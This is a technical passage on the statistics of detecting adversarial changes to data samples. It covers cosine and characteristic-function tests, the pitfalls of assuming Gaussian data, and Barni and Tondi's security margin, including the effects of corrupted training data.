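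If the data are Gaussian with the same variance, no test works. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) states its thresholds in terms of *c* = *r*√(ln *n*), which is about 1.5 here. An attacker can avoid detection as *n* grows if *c* is below π/√2 ≈ 2.2. The proof also gives a bound for 10,000 features. Its Markov chain would leave any given feature in place with probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the attacker can nearly always move all of them and still produce exactly Gaussian data. The false-alarm and miss rates of any test therefore add up to at least 0.9999.

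A tester who wrongly assumes Laplace data would expect almost no errors. But on Gaussian data, the sum has the same standard deviation of about 71 and an average of only 0.00003, so the test would flag about half the clean samples and miss about half the attacks. Calibrating the threshold would reduce false alarms to 5%, but it would also reduce power to 5%.

A defender who makes the opposite mistake, assuming that non-Gaussian data are Gaussian, would conclude that the attack is undetectable and might not look for it, although a simple test would find it. An attacker who makes the same mistake would choose moves that preserve a Gaussian distribution, and the cosine test would detect them in Laplace data.

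### Why matching the variance is not enough

For symmetric data, the average cosine is the characteristic function φ(*v*) = E cos(*vX*) evaluated at the frequency *v* = π/*r*. Near zero, φ(*v*) is about 1 − *v*²/2 for every distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Distributions that match in these two moments therefore have characteristic functions that nearly agree at low frequencies, which correspond to broad features of the distribution. A small fixed move corresponds to a high frequency, where the two moments constrain φ only weakly.

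At *v* = 0.5, φ is 0.88 for Gaussian data and 0.89 for Laplace data. At *v* = 2π, the frequency for moves of half a standard deviation, φ is 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Gaussian data and 0.048 for Laplace data. The Gaussian density is very smooth, so a rapid wave averaged over it cancels almost completely. The Laplace density has a sharp corner at zero, so the wave cancels much less completely.

A uniform distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 runs from −√3 to √3. The table gives the number of features at which Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the cosine test's error rates are at most 10%.

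| Change to each feature | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2,000 | 550 |
| 1.15, a third of the uniform range | 7,600 | 102 | 103 |
| 1.73, half the uniform range | 124 | 33 | No number is enough |

In the last row, an attacker with uniform data can add √3 to every negative value and subtract √3 from every positive one. This swaps the two halves of the range and leaves the data uniform, so no test can detect it. Here a larger change is easier to hide than a smaller one, contrary to what Mendelson and colleagues conjecture for Gaussian data.

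Matching more moments does not solve the problem either. Suppose Gaussian values with a variance of 11/12 are each rounded to the nearest whole number. Rounding adds about 1/12 to the variance, so the results have a variance very close to 1 and a fourth moment of 2.99, nearly matching the standard Gaussian values of 1 and 3. But if an attacker moves one value by 0.5, it is no longer a whole number, and the defender can detect the change from that value alone. Sensor readings and pixel values often have a similar fixed resolution. An attacker who can choose the size of each move can avoid this kind of detection by using whole steps.

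The proximity test depends much less on the distribution's detail because it responds to the overall size of the data. Smirnov notes this difference, describing the parity test as a normality test and pointing out that the tests of Mendelson and colleagues also apply to other data. The parity and cosine tests can detect smaller changes because they use more of the distribution's detail, but a surrogate is more likely to get that detail wrong.

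### Can clean data expose a wrong assumption?

A defender who suspects such an error can compute the average cosine on clean data. The average should be near 0.048 if the Laplace assumption is right, and indistinguishable from zero if the data are Gaussian. One clean sample of 10,000 independent features is enough to tell these cases apart, because the average then has a standard error of 0.007.

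A clean sample about as large as the samples under test can show whether the cosine test is likely to work, because the average cosine the test needs to guarantee 10% errors on 10,000 features is at least 0.021, three times the standard error. The defender does not have to measure the Gaussian value of 0.000000003, because no practical test could use it.

The check works only if the defender examines the right property. In the example with rounded data, comparing means, variances and even fourth moments would reveal almost nothing. A low average cosine shows that the cosine test will fail, but does not rule out a better test. To conclude that the attack is undetectable, the defender needs the impossibility proof. That proof assumes that the data are exactly Gaussian, which no finite reference sample can confirm.

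Network features are neither independent nor identically distributed, so a single input with 10,000 features doesn't provide 10,000 independent observations of one distribution. The defender can estimate the false alarm rate by running the complete test on many clean inputs, but the estimate applies only to inputs like those in the reference set.

### A security margin that needs no fitted shape

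Some guarantees rely on long sequences instead of a fitted distribution. In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) consider a defender who sees *n* values and must decide whether they came from a clean source or an abnormal one. The attacker starts with abnormal values and disguises them as clean ones, changing them by an average of at most *L* per value. Mendelson and colleagues instead set a minimum change.

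Barni and Tondi restrict the defender to tests that depend only on how often each value occurs in a sequence. For long sequences, Hoeffding's test is the best of these, whatever the attacker does. If the defender lets the false-alarm exponent approach zero, the acceptance region shrinks towards the clean distribution, so the attacker has to match it almost exactly.

The smallest average change per value that achieves this is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. This is the Wasserstein distance used earlier for minimax tests, except that each move can be measured by something other than ordinary distance. Barni and Tondi call the earth mover's distance the security margin. If *L* is below the margin, the defender can make both error rates fall exponentially with *n*; otherwise, the attacker can prevent this.

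Suppose each value is 0 or 1, and 70% of clean values and 30% of abnormal values are 1. The attacker can match the clean proportions by changing 40% of the values from 0 to 1, so the margin is 0.4. Random noise that flips 40% of the values would do less harm because it would also turn some 1s into 0s. The share of 1s would rise only to 46%, which the defender could still distinguish from 70%.

The margin shows whether detection is possible in the long run, but not how many values the defender needs. In the same example, if *L* is 0.1, the miss rate can fall like e^(−0.19*n*), and about 24 values reduce it by a factor of 100. If *L* is 0.35, still below the margin, it falls like e^(−0.0058*n*), and the same reduction takes about 800 values. These rates are for long sequences, so the counts are rough.

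The defender does not need to know the clean distribution in advance. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013), both players have only training sequences from the clean source. The defender pools the training and test sequences, computes the relative entropy of each sequence's proportions with respect to the pooled proportions, and adds the two values, weighted by sequence length. For small differences, if the training sequence is *c* times as long as the test sequence, this score is about *c*/(1 + *c*) of what it would be if the clean distribution were known. That is about half when the sequences are equally long and about 91% when the training sequence is ten times as long.

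At a fixed false-alarm exponent, uncertainty about the clean distribution helps the attacker. But Barni and Tondi (2014) prove that the security margin, the largest change the defender can withstand, is exactly the same as with a known distribution, provided the training sequence grows in proportion to the test sequence. As both grow, the training proportions approach the true clean distribution. Errors still become rare more slowly than they would if the distribution were known. The result also holds when the attacker and defender have different training sequences.

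The result changes if the attacker can corrupt the training data. In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, Barni and Tondi (2017) let the attacker add fake values that make up a share α of the final training sequence. For 0-or-1 values, this reduces the margin by α/(1 − α). In the example, the margin falls from 0.40 to 0.29 when α is 10%, and to zero when α is about 29%. At zero, the defender can't reliably distinguish the sources even if the attacker leaves the test sequence alone. An attacker who can choose which genuine values to replace can reduce the margin to zero by replacing only 20% of them.

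Three other assumptions limit these results. The sources are memoryless (each value is independent of the others), the defender uses only first-order statistics (the proportions of the values), and the sequences are long.

The margin can understate how well a test could separate clean from abnormal values when their order differs. Suppose clean values are independent fair coin tosses and abnormal ones alternate between 0 and 1. Both have the same proportions of 0s and 1s, so the margin is zero, but a test that compares successive values would quickly tell them apart. If clean values instead come in long runs, their proportions vary more than those of independent values, and a test based on proportions produces more false alarms than the theory predicts.

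### Computing the margin from Gaussian surrogates

A defender may still use Gaussian surrogates to calculate the margin. For squared error in one dimension, the effect of this choice has a simple form. Let the clean and abnormal distributions have means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. For any way of pairing clean values *X* with abnormal values *Y*,

E(*X* − *Y*)² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

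Only the covariance depends on the pairing, so the attack with the smallest total squared error makes the covariance as large as possible. It pairs values of equal rank, from the lowest with the lowest to the highest with the highest. If *x* < *x*′ and *y* < *y*′, pairing *x* with *y*′ and *x*′ with *y* would raise the total squared error by 2(*x*′ − *x*)(*y*′ − *y*).

A quantile function gives the value at each rank. Let ρ now be the correlation between the quantile functions of the two distributions, over ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1. The largest covariance is then ρσ₁σ₂, and the margin is

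(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ)

The three terms measure differences in location, spread and shape. For two Gaussians, each quantile function is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so ρ is 1 and the shape term is zero. Barni and Tondi point out that the same is true of any two distributions of the same form, such as two Laplace distributions.

If the defender replaces both distributions with Gaussians that have the correct means and variances, the first two terms stay the same and the third becomes zero. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the Gaussian margin is never larger than the true margin. It is smaller by at most 2σ₁σ₂, because two quantile functions both increase with rank and so cannot be negatively correlated.

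For example, suppose clean values are Gaussian and abnormal ones are Laplace, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Their Gaussian surrogates are identical, so the surrogate margin is zero. The true correlation ρ is about 0.981, which gives a true margin of about 0.037. To disguise the abnormal data, an attacker must change them by a root mean square of about 0.19 standard deviations. If the abnormal values are instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, ρ is 0.80, the margin is 0.40, and the root-mean-square change must be at least 0.64 standard deviations.

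This protection depends on correct moments. If both true distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the defender estimates the abnormal standard deviation as 1.5, the surrogates give a margin of 0.25. The true margin is zero if the distributions are identical.

It also depends on measuring the attack by squared error. Attacks on images are often limited instead by the largest change to any pixel. For such limits in one dimension, Barni and Tondi show that pairing values of equal rank is again the best attack, and that the margin is the largest difference within any pair. Suppose clean values are uniform between −1 and 1 and abnormal ones are uniform between −2 and 2. The attacker can halve every abnormal value, which changes none by more than 1, so the true margin is 1. The two Gaussian surrogates with the correct moments have unbounded tails and differ from each other in spread,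 so the difference between paired values has no upper limit. A defender who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the attacker fails under any limit on the largest change.
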